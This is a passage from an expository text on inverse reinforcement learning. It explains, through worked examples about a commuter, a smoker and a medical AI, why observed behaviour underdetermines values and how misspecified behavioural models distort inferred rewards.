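Suppose the commuter takes up swimming, and consider only two states, home and pool. At home she can stay in, which is worth 0 to her, or go to the pool, which is worth −1 because she dreads the journey. At the pool she swims and goes home, which is worth 2. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a round trip is worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 0.8$ when she sets out. A round trip is also worth 0.8 to another woman, who values setting out at 0.8 because she enjoys it and gets nothing from the swim.

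| | Dreads the journey, loves the swim | Enjoys setting out, indifferent to the swim |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for staying in | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for going to the pool | −1 | 0.8 |
| Reward for swimming and going home | 2 | 0 |
| Long-run value of going now | 4.21 | 4.21 |
| Long-run value of staying in now | 3.79 | 3.79 |

Both women value going 0.42 more than not going, so with a softmax strength of 1 each goes about 60 per cent of the time. An agent that watched them for a lifetime couldn't tell which one loved swimming.

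The second reward function comes from the first by *potential shaping*. Pick any function $\Phi$, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for every transition to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the example, $\Phi$ is 2 at the pool and 0 at home. Going to the pool gains $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. Leaving it loses 2, but one step later, so at the moment of setting out that loss also counts for 1.8. The changes cancel like this along every path, apart from the $-\Phi(s)$ of the state where the path begins. Every action available in that state loses the same amount:

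$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

A person's choices depend only on the differences in value between her options, so they stay the same if the value of every option rises or falls by the same amount. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives an everyday example of the ambiguity, in which someone who moves from A to B may like B or dislike A.

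### What the behaviour does settle

A second kind of change is just as hard to detect. The commuter's bus gets her to work on time nine times in ten, and taking it is worth 1 to her on average. Every ride could be worth 1, or an on-time ride could be worth 2 and a late one −8, since $0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 8 = 1$. An on-time ride could also be worth 0 and a late one 10, because being late gets her out of the morning meeting. Only the average affects her decision, so changing the rewards for an action's possible outcomes doesn't change her behaviour as long as the average stays the same.

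Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions produce the same softmax behaviour only if they differ by these two kinds of change. Neither kind alters how a reward function ranks policies in that environment. The agent can therefore adopt any reward function that fits the behaviour and still rank every policy correctly, provided that the person does choose by softmax and the agent acts in the environment where it learned.

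The agent needs almost no understanding of the commuter to get this far. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) begins with a reward function equal to the logarithm of the probability of each action. If the commuter walks on 80 per cent of dry mornings and takes the bus on the rest, the reward for walking is $\ln 0.8$, or −0.22, and the reward for taking the bus is $\ln 0.2$, or −1.61. This doesn't explain her choices, because it only rewards her for doing what she usually does. Yet it fits her behaviour exactly, and in the same environment it gives the correct difference in value between any two policies.

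A person who never made mistakes would reveal less. If the commuter always takes the best action, the reward functions that fit her behaviour must all rank that action highest, but they can rank the others differently. Walking every day shows that she prefers it to the bus and to a taxi, but not which of those she would choose with a sprained ankle. A softmax commuter's occasional bus and taxi rides would show that. Skalse and Abate show that optimal behaviour leaves part of the ranking of policies undetermined in every environment except the smallest possible one, which has one state and two actions. An agent can be sure of finding the full set of optimal policies only if the person reveals every action that ties for best. If she likes two routes equally but always takes the same one, the agent can't tell that the other suits her equally well.

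### A slightly different environment

An agent usually learns someone's values in order to use them in new circumstances, where the same ambiguity can do a lot of damage. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. If the agent learns from softmax or optimal behaviour and then plans in an environment whose transition probabilities differ in at least one state, two reward functions that fit the behaviour can be a distance of 1 apart in the new environment, whatever that behaviour was. The same is true if the discount factor differs at all, as long as the person's choice affects what happens next in at least one state.

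A tiny change in the environment can cause a large error. In the bus example, suppose roadworks reduce the share of punctual buses from 90 to 89 per cent. If every ride is worth 1, the average stays at 1. If an on-time ride is worth 101 and a late one −899, the average was also 1 before the roadworks, but it falls to −9 afterwards.

Potential shaping has the same effect when the discount factor changes. If $\Phi$ is −100 at the pool, the first swimmer's journey is worth −91 and her swim 102. At a discount factor of 0.9, a round trip is still worth 0.8. At 0.89 it is worth about −0.2, so an agent planning with these rewards would keep her at home. With her original rewards, the trip would be worth 0.78 and the agent would send her to the pool. An agent might deliberately use a different discount factor from hers, for instance because it thinks she gives too little weight to the future.

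The theorems describe the worst case, and an agent with a sensible prior would give little weight to implausible values such as −899 for a late bus. Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the candidate reward functions can help. For instance, if only one transition in the environment carries any reward, no two candidates can differ by potential shaping. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, candidates can't differ by moving reward between outcomes. Such restrictions help only if the person's real reward function satisfies them.

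The second restriction also removes less of the problem than it seems to. Economists commonly define rewards over states and actions, and they average the term $\gamma\Phi(s')$ over the outcomes the person expects. The shaping then depends on the probabilities of the old environment. Rawat and Rust note that reward functions that fit behaviour equally well in that environment can predict different behaviour once those probabilities change. The logarithmic reward is an extreme case because it makes every state equally good to be in, so where an action leads never matters. If a bridge on the commuter's route collapsed, this reward would still predict that she sets out on foot on 80 per cent of dry mornings.

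### Observing several environments

A day of free buses can help show whether someone avoids the bus for exercise or to save money, and other changes to the environment can remove much of this ambiguity. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) study a person who always acts optimally and whose rewards depend only on the state. They distinguish ambiguity that can be removed by observing the person in more environments from ambiguity that would remain regardless.

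The ambiguity that no experiment can remove is mostly about the units of reward. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, changes no choice in any environment. Experiments also cannot rule out the reward function that is zero everywhere. Amin and Singh call these cases *representational* unidentifiability. They call it *experimental* unidentifiability when a single environment lacks the choices that would distinguish two reward functions.

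An experimenter who can set the transition probabilities freely, as a psychologist can rearrange a maze for a mouse, can eliminate the experimental kind with a small, logarithmic number of environments. To see why so few can be enough, suppose the person's best state has value 1 and her worst has value 0. The experimenter offers her a choice between a third state for certain and a lottery with an even chance of the best and the worst. If she takes the third state, it is worth at least 0.5, and the next lottery can offer a 75 per cent chance of the best. Each choice halves the range of possible values, so ten choices fix the third state's value to within a thousandth. An experimenter with only a fixed menu of environments can repeatedly pick the one that should reveal most. Amin and Singh show that this does as well as the best possible selection, up to logarithmic factors.

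If the person's choices follow softmax, observing them in two environments may be enough to determine the rewards up to a constant. Rawat and Rust report that Cao and co-authors proved this in 2021 for environments whose transition probabilities differ sufficiently. A change to the reward function leaves behaviour the same in both environments only if it amounts to potential shaping in both, and when the environments differ enough, only adding a constant meets that condition.

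An agent that serves a commuter has to wait for her circumstances to change, for example through a fare rise, a new job or a move, because it can't rearrange her city the way an experimenter can rearrange a maze. Some of these changes could affect what she wants as well as what she can do.

### When beliefs and patience are hidden too

So far the agent has known what the person expects to happen and how she discounts the future. Economists who study *dynamic discrete choice*, meaning repeated choices among a limited set of options with effects that unfold over time, have to consider that both may be unknown. Suppose an annual flu jab causes the commuter 0.5 in discomfort now and, if it works, brings her a benefit $B$ one step later. If she believes that it works with probability $p$, the advantage of having it is $\gamma p B - 0.5$. If she has the jab in about 60 per cent of years, a softmax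 strength of 1 implies an advantage of 0.4. At least three different combinations of her discount factor $\gamma$, her belief $p$ and the benefit $B$ fit that record.

| | Discount factor | Believed chance that the jab works | Value of the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts the vaccine | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Cares little about flu | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives little weight to the future | 0.45 | 1 | 2 |

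Evidence that the vaccine works might persuade the first woman to have it more often, but it would not sway the other two, who are already convinced that it works.

In an environment with ten states and three actions, a person's policy consists of 20 independent numbers, two probabilities for each state. The reward function has 30 numbers, the discount factor adds one, and the person's beliefs about where each action leads add 270. Without further assumptions, the 20 numbers cannot determine these 301 unknowns.

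According to Rawat and Rust, economists often assume *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, so the analyst can estimate those beliefs from what actually happens. Many also take the discount factor as known, and they may assume that they know the reward for one reference action in each state, such as doing nothing. The analyst can then calculate the other rewards. The logarithm of the odds between two actions gives the difference in their long-run values, and the known reward fixes the long-run value of the reference action. Together these give the long-run values of all the other actions, which the analyst uses to work out their rewards.

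Relying so heavily on the reference action is risky. Suppose an economist assumes that the bus is worth 0 to the commuter in all weathers, when she actually enjoys it more in the rain. The model will wrongly attribute the difference to how she feels about walking in the rain. It will still fit her behaviour perfectly, but it may be wrong about the effects of changes that nobody has tried. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* replaces the reference action with a more general condition, which can instead fix the average reward in each state. In medicine, for example, analysts could take that average from recorded outcomes under standard care. They would not need to name an action whose reward is known, but they would still need information beyond the choices themselves to set the average.

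Some questions can be answered reliably even when behaviour doesn't determine the rewards. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and co-authors showing that certain predictions about new conditions are the same under every reward function that fits the behaviour. They also cite a 2024 result that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify both the rewards and the discount factors.

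### Predicting choices under new conditions

Hidden beliefs can limit prediction even when the goal is known. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study this for AI systems in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. Their observer sees what the system does and how well each outcome serves its goal. The system correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it, but the observer can't see its beliefs about why its decisions have those effects.

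In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B to cure as many patients as possible. B works for 60 per cent of patients and A for 40 per cent, so the AI prescribes B. A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a particular level. Two fifths of the original patients had that level naturally. B worked for all of them and A for half.

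For the other three fifths of patients, nobody has seen what either treatment does at the new level. The AI may therefore believe that B would work for between 40 and 100 per cent of all patients, and A for between 20 and 80 per cent. It could believe, consistently with the data, that B would work for 80 per cent and A for 20, and go on prescribing B, or that B would work for 40 per cent and A for 80, and switch to A.

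The uncertainty shrinks if the new condition was already common. If nine tenths of the original patients had that blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, B would work for at least 90 per cent of patients and A for at most 55 per cent, so the observer could be certain that the AI wouldn't prescribe A. Bellot and colleagues give the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision like this, and they prove that watching the system in more environments narrows the bounds. But if the system learns only that something about the patients has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision.

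This reasoning also applies to people, and an observer of people is worse off because their goals are also hidden. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI whose real goal differs from the outcome that the observer measures. Without an assumption about how the two are related, past behaviour gives no information about what the AI will do under the new conditions. But if a good measured outcome means that the outcome the AI really wants is at least 90 per cent likely to be good too, past behaviour does constrain the prediction, although less tightly than when the goal is visible. An imperfect measure of what someone wants is therefore quite useful, but its link to her real goal has to be assumed or supported by other evidence.

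### Planners and rewards

All the results so far assume that the agent knows how values turn into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They call the unknown link a *planner*, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. It contains all of a person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The agent sees only the policy and has to split it into a planner and a reward function, which is a bit like recovering two numbers from their product.

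Armstrong and Mindermann first show that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. This planner returns the same policy whatever reward function it receives. The commuter's walks are therefore compatible with a love of exercise, a hatred of it, or a desire unrelated to walking. An agent that knows nothing about the planner has learned nothing about her values, even if it can predict her every move. Whatever it then does on her behalf, under some reward function it will fall short of the best possible result by at least half the largest shortfall it could have caused. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *no-free-lunch* result, after a family of theorems showing that no learning method succeeds without assumptions. They relate it to David Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

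Researchers normally escape such results by preferring simpler explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. The second step of the argument shows that this preference doesn't exclude a planner that ignores what a person wants, even though such a planner looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they describe three absurd explanations that are very simple by this measure.

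| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about the commuter |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns her actual policy whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and acts as she does anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always picks the worst option |

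A program for each of the three absurd pairs needs only her policy and a few extra lines, such as "give 1 if this is the action the policy would choose". No planner and reward function that fit her behaviour can be much simpler than the policy, because adding one brief instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns a program for the pair into a program for the policy. The three absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation of her behaviour can be.

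A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to separate what the commuter wants from the biases that affect her choices. In one experiment on *anchoring*, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to specify the strength of each such effect. The policy already includes these effects but doesn't identify them as mistakes. Judgements about what counts as a mistake also vary between cultures, and the same person's judgements can vary with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of a realistic explanation.

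Another of their results doesn't depend on the conjecture. Suppose the agent had the correct planner and reward function. If it reversed the sign of every reward and made the planner reverse the signs back before doing anything else, the pair would still produce the same behaviour, and the program would be barely longer. The agent therefore can't use a preference for simplicity to distinguish someone's values from their exact opposite.

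Observing the person in more environments doesn't help either. It helps when the planner is known, because rival reward functions then lead to different choices, but here the planner can change along with the reward function. If each state includes which environment the person is in, a single policy can describe what she does in all of them, and the same three explanations fit that policy. If the commuter walks on a day when buses are free, the anti-greedy explanation is that she hates walking on such days. Bob's smoking is a smaller version of this problem, because "values smoking" and "addicted" are also different ways to split one policy into a planner and a reward function.

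Simplicity can still be useful once the planner is fixed. Shehab and colleagues assume softmax choice and let the reward function change at every step, which leaves infinitely many sequences of reward functions that fit a given policy. They choose a sequence with the fewest changes, and prove that their algorithm finds one efficiently. They also look for rewards built from as few features as possible. Neither criterion guarantees finding the person's real reward function, but fixing the planner rules out the absurd pairs of planner and reward function.

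### Objections to the no-free-lunch argument

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the correct planner and reward function, while every absurd pair takes a million pages. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this and limit their claim to reasonable languages, which have short programs for a few basic operations, such as applying a planner, finding the largest number in a list and reversing a sign. What makes a language reasonable in general is an open question. But choosing the language gives little practical help in finding the correct pair, because anyone designing a language to favour that pair would have to know it first.

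Other critics have suggested different measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy. It doesn't exclude the other two pairs either if the planner can read the program that computes the rewards. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the rewards fails because each absurd pair has one trivially simple half. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy one in the rest.

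A more natural objection is that people work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but their theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, so they conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from watching behaviour. They call these beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational *normative assumptions*. An example might be that someone who winces at every step isn't enjoying her walk. If people rely on such assumptions, developers could try to build them into an agent and let it learn the rest from data. Nobody yet knows how many the agent would need, and where people disagree about what is rational, someone would have to decide whose assumptions to use.

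Looking inside the person's head might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one pair of cards could beat her hand, and Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably doesn't have that pair. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and have concluded from his confidence that he does have it. The two reward functions are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call. An observer who could read the procedure in Alice's head could tell whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but only after establishing which part of the procedure represented the cards and which represented Bob.

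## How errors in the behavioural model reach the inferred values

Any behavioural model an agent assumes will be at least slightly wrong, because the real link between values and actions is so complicated. *Misspecification* means that the assumed model is not the one that produced the behaviour. Some of these errors are harmless, but others can make an agent infer the exact opposite of what a person values.

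### Good predictions and wrong values

Training usually rewards a model for predicting things that an observer can record. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt explains why this can fail when the aim is to learn something hidden. If one of the models under consideration is true, then with enough data it will normally predict best, and its hidden variables will be right too. If none of them is true, the best predictor's hidden variables need not match reality, so a variable labelled "utility" may not represent the person's utility.

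In Steinhardt's example, a shopper prefers cold drinks on warm days, but the data don't include the temperature. Suppose a cold drink is worth 2 more to her than a hot one on warm days, and 2 less on cool days. With a softmax strength of 1, she buys a cold drink 88 per cent of the time on warm days and 12 per cent of the time on cool ones. She buys from a park kiosk, where nine in ten of her visits fall on warm days, and from a station café, where one in ten do. The agent considers only models in which her preference depends on the place.

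| | Kiosk | Café |
|---|---|---|
| Cold drinks as a share of purchases | 80% | 20% |
| Inferred advantage of a cold drink | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| True advantage on a warm day | 2 | 2 |
| True advantage on a cool day | −2 | −2 |

The best model matches her purchases at each place exactly, but it attributes the effect of the weather to the place and makes her preferences look weaker than they are. In a heatwave it would predict that she buys a cold drink on 20 per cent of her visits to the café, so an agent using it to order for her there would bring her hot tea, even though she would buy a cold drink on 88 per cent of those visits.

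A longer record wouldn't help, because the error doesn't come from a shortage of data. Steinhardt compares it to fitting a straight line to a curve, where the best line depends on which part of the curve the data cover. He suggests judging inferred values by whether they give good predictions in many situations, including some that never occurred, but admits it is unclear how to train a model on situations without data.

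One reader replied that a capable learner would notice that the line fitted badly and try a curve. That could work for the drinks, if the agent thought to look up the weather, but it helps less with the behavioural model itself. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that planners that imply opposite values can fit the same behaviour perfectly, so the learner may never see a bad fit that would prompt it to switch models.

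### Which errors do no harm

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out exactly which errors the standard models can tolerate when the agent has unlimited data. If the agent needs the correct ranking of all policies, the softmax model tolerates only a wrong value for the strength $\beta$. If the agent needs only the best policy, softmax tolerates many more errors, while a model in which people always act optimally tolerates none.

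To state this exactly, let $f$ be the assumed behavioural model and $g$ the real one. Each turns a reward function into a policy. The person's reward function is $R^*$, so the agent observes the policy $g(R^*)$ and settles on a reward function $R_h$ that would produce the same policy under its own model:

$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

The assumed model is *robust* to the error if every such $R_h$ is equivalent to $R^*$. Equivalence can mean that the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, or only that they have the same optimal policies.

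| Assumed model | The whole ranking is right if and only if | The best policies are right if and only if |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | the person follows softmax, with any positive strength | she takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often |
| Optimal choice | never guaranteed | she takes all the best actions and no others, so there is no error |

A wrong strength changes the scale of the inferred values but not their order, so it does no harm when only the order matters. If the commuter walks on 73 per cent of mornings and the true strength is 1, walking is worth 1 more to her than the bus. An agent that assumed a strength of 0.5 would infer an advantage of 2 and would double all her other values too. The strength did matter in the earlier calculation with three walks, because the agent was comparing hypotheses whose rewards had fixed sizes. The scale would also matter if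 the agent had to weigh her comfort against somebody else's.

Now suppose she walks on 60 per cent of mornings, takes a taxi on 30 per cent and the bus on 10 per cent. She likes the bus better than a taxi, but takes taxis more often because the taxi app is the first icon on her phone. Softmax correctly implies that she likes walking best, but wrongly implies that she prefers taxis to the bus. The mistake would matter only when she couldn't walk.

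Even the weaker guarantee fails if a bias makes the wrong action the most common one. If Bob is addicted, he smokes more often than not, so a softmax model that omits his craving implies that he values smoking. The optimality model is even more sensitive to errors, because a single mistaken taxi ride would imply that the commuter likes taxis as much as walking.

### A slightly wrong discount factor

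Softmax also needs a discount factor and the probabilities of each action's outcomes. Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that an error in either removes even the guarantee about the best policies. However, a wrong discount factor is harmless if the person's choices don't affect what happens next. Skalse and Abate supposed at the time that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking.

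Skalse and Abate (2024) found, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, that a small error in the behavioural model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward function. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, for identical rankings of policies, to 1, for opposite ones. However small the error in the discount factor, an agent using any of the standard behavioural models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward function and the true one. The same holds for an error in the transition probabilities. Almost any two reward functions picked at random are about 0.5 apart, so a guarantee of 0.5 would be worth very little. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary a good deal, so a small error in the discount factor is hard to avoid.

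The cause is potential shaping, which cancels out only at the discount factor it was designed for. In the swimming example, a difference of 0.01 in the discount factor was enough to make the agent keep the swimmer at home. Her behaviour does not limit how large the shaping can be.

Skalse and Abate illustrate an error in the transition probabilities with a grid that has a slippery floor, where a step to the right is equally likely to end straight to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these outcomes, while another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. A step to the right on the slippery floor is worth 1 on average under both, but on a dry floor, where every step goes straight, it is worth −1 under the second. An agent that watched someone head right and wrongly assumed the floor was dry would conclude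 that she likes moving straight to the right, when she may dislike it.

### Nearly identical behaviour, opposite values

Another of the 2024 results covers any *continuous* behavioural model, meaning one in which a small enough change in the rewards produces only a small change in behaviour. Softmax is an example. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any distance below 1 and any difference in behaviour, however small, there are two reward functions that are further apart than that distance but produce policies that differ by less than that amount. This matters even if the agent's model is otherwise perfect, because a finite record gives only an estimate of someone's policy.

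The proof starts with two commuters who are almost indifferent between walking and taking the bus. One values walking 0.01 more than the bus and walks on 50.25 per cent of mornings, while the other values it 0.01 less and walks on 49.75 per cent. The two rank the options in opposite orders, so the distance between their reward functions is 1, but an observer would need tens of thousands of mornings to tell them apart.

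Considering only reward functions above a certain size does not exclude such cases, because potential shaping can make any reward function larger without affecting any choice. Adding the same large shaping term to both women's rewards satisfies the size requirement but leaves their rankings opposite.

This is a worst-case result, so one bad pair of reward functions is enough to break the guarantee, even if the inference would work for nearly all the others. Skalse and Abate point out that if the agent knows which reward functions are likely, and its model is robust among those, the inferred values will be close to the true ones with high probability. The mistake in the example also does little harm, because putting the first commuter on the bus would leave her only 0.01 worse off each morning. But people sometimes respond weakly to things that matter a lot to them. A woman who chooses a pension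 almost at random because she can't follow the forms may care very much about not being poor at 80.

### How large the error is in ordinary cases

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) gave a more hopeful analysis of whether improving the behavioural model reliably improves the inferred rewards. Their first result is discouraging. When actions can vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, then for any record of behaviour there is a possible human who differs only slightly from the assumed model but whose rewards the agent would get badly wrong. But they constructed this human by altering the behaviour at exactly the actions in the record, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

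Their main result excludes such cases by assuming that behaviour is *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't make her more likely to choose vanilla again. Under this assumption,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

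The true reward parameters are $\theta^*$ and the inferred ones are $\tilde\theta$. The person's real policy is $\pi^*$ and the assumed one is $\tilde\pi$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how badly the assumed policy predicts the real one and is zero when they agree. The constant $c$ is larger when behaviour responds more sharply to the rewards. Halving the divergence halves the upper bound on the squared error in the inferred reward parameters.

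Hong and colleagues also derive limits for particular biases. If a person discounts the future by $\gamma^*$ and the model assumes $\tilde\gamma$, the divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,\lvert \tilde\gamma - \gamma^* \rvert$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward. This is proportional to the error, but it can be loose. With two actions, rewards of up to 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the limit is about 3.6. A model could stay within it while giving a probability of 0.02 per cent to something the person does half the time.

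The experiments are more encouraging than this limit. In small grid worlds with simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control over events, the error in the inferred rewards grew no faster than the error in the model. Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The agent had to infer the pad's position from how they flew. It started with a model of near-perfect play, and its estimate steadily improved as the researchers mixed in more of a policy trained to imitate the players. This is good evidence that a modest error in the model need not be disastrous when the mistakes come from real people. However, the hidden goal was a single number, and each improvement moved the model directly towards the policy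 it was meant to match, which someone building a theory of human bias can't ensure.

Skalse and Abate object to how Hong and colleagues measure distance. Doubling every reward changes the parameters a lot without changing any ranking, while the two nearly indifferent commuters have almost the same parameters but opposite rankings. The squared distance between these commuters is only 0.0004, compared with a distance of 1 on Skalse and Abate's scale. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and part of the dispute is whether a small preference in the wrong direction counts as a small error.

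Their other objections concern the assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and don't establish how often strong log-concavity holds. They give a simple navigation problem in which it fails. They also treat partial identifiability as a separate issue, but strong log-concavity requires different parameters to produce different behaviour, so the favourable bound doesn't apply where potential shaping can change the reward without changing behaviour.

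### More accurate models of bias

This is hard to test on real people because nobody knows their true reward functions, and their own reports of what they value may be biased. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore simulated people with known rewards and known biases, such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They measured how much probability an agent assigned to the true reward function after observing each simulated person.

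When the agent treated a systematically biased person as rational apart from random noise, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In one set of environments with 64 possible reward functions, an agent with a uniform prior would start by giving the true one a probability of 1 in 64, but a confident agent with the wrong model can push that probability much lower. Knowing the kind of bias helped a good deal, even when the agent was wrong about its strength. For example, an agent might know that someone is short-sighted but not how short-sighted.

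Chan and colleagues also found that biased behaviour can reveal more about a person's values than rational behaviour, provided the agent models the bias correctly. In their driving example, a rational driver behaves the same whether she likes high or low speeds. A short-sighted driver who likes high speeds starts to overtake on the right, while one who likes low speeds merges and stays in her lane. All but one of the biases they tested had some setting at which the agent learned more than it could from a perfectly rational person. These results suggest that research on the psychology of bias would help agents infer values, whether researchers write the biases into the model by hand or train it on cases where the values are known.

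An agent can also be wrong about which options a person had. Suppose a tram line has opened near the commuter's home. She would prefer the tram to walking by 1, but she hasn't heard of it, so she walks every morning. An agent that thinks she is choosing between the two multiplies by $e$, after each walk, the odds that she prefers walking. After ten walks it gives odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer, although the walks are no evidence of how she feels about trams. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied errors of this kind in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, and Skalse and Abate cite their work as showing that the effects can be catastrophic.

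### Keeping a set of possible rewards

Another approach is to assume less about how people choose, and to accept a less definite answer. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, don't specify the probability of each action. They assume only a limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far each observed person $k$ falls short of the best possible result, and keep every reward function $r$ that respects all the limits:

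$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

Here $J_r(\pi)$ is the discounted reward that policy $\pi$ earns under $r$. The rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1, since otherwise shrinking them all would satisfy any limit.

Suppose the commuter walks on 80 per cent of mornings and takes the bus on the rest, and the agent assumes that she falls short by at most 0.1.

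| Reward for walking | Bus | Taxi | Her shortfall | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.06 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.08 | Yes |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | No |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | No |

The agent can conclude that the commuter doesn't greatly prefer taxis and that she cares about something besides walking, but it can't tell whether she prefers walking to the bus. A second person can narrow the set of possible reward functions. If the commuter's sister shares her values, always walks and falls short by at most 0.05, the second row drops out. Adding people never enlarges the set, and the true reward function stays in it as long as the limits are correct.

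Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees about the truly best policy, which hold even if nobody in the data follows it. If a mixture of the observed people's policies comes close to the best policy, the best policy is nearly optimal under every reward function left in the set. The same can hold even if everyone performs badly, as long as their combined data rule out each seriously wrong reward function. To rule these out, the limits must be tight as well as correct. In one experiment, 20 simulated people crossed a grid with 20 shortcuts, each knowing only one. Under the learned rewards, the best policy fell short of optimal by 0.39 with one person's data and by 0.04 with all 20. Maximum entropy IRL barely improved, from 0.56 to 0.55, because it assigned high rewards to what these people usually did.

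The guarantees don't ensure that every reward function in the set is useful. A reward function that rewards everything equally stays in the set however much data there is, just as the all-zero reward function did for Ng and Russell. Kim and colleagues therefore select the reward function that gives the observed people's behaviour the largest advantage over some policy known to be worse. The method also uses the discount factor and the transition probabilities to calculate each shortfall, so errors in those can still affect the result. If nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually. However, a limit that is too tight can exclude the true reward function.

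No choice of limit is enough to infer that only abstaining has value for someone like Bob. He smokes at 73 per cent of opportunities, so he falls short by 0.27 if only smoking has value for him and by 0.73 if only abstaining does. A limit of 0.3 keeps the first possibility and excludes the second, while a limit of 0.8 keeps both. Any limit loose enough to allow the larger shortfall also allows the smaller one. The method can also use information that one person does better than another. Knowing that a former smoker with the same values is better off than Bob would exclude the first possibility, but the agent would have to learn this from something other than Bob's smoking.

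## Learning from behaviour that unfolds over months and years

Bob's smoking alone can't show whether he values cigarettes, but a year of his life contains much more than smoking. He might buy nicotine patches in January, then throw away a full packet of cigarettes in March and drive to a petrol station at midnight to buy another. A long record can show a plan from its first step to its result, as well as the times when someone abandons a plan or regrets following it. But long records of a single person are scarce, and the person's values may change before the record ends.

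### Plans and reversals

The usual behavioural model can explain some human behaviour only as noise. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, points out that a rational person with stable rewards and exponential discounting wouldn't decide to start a diet tomorrow and then drop the plan when tomorrow came. She also wouldn't pay to remove one of her own options, since she could just ignore it. Yet some people pay a personal trainer to force them out of bed at six in the morning.

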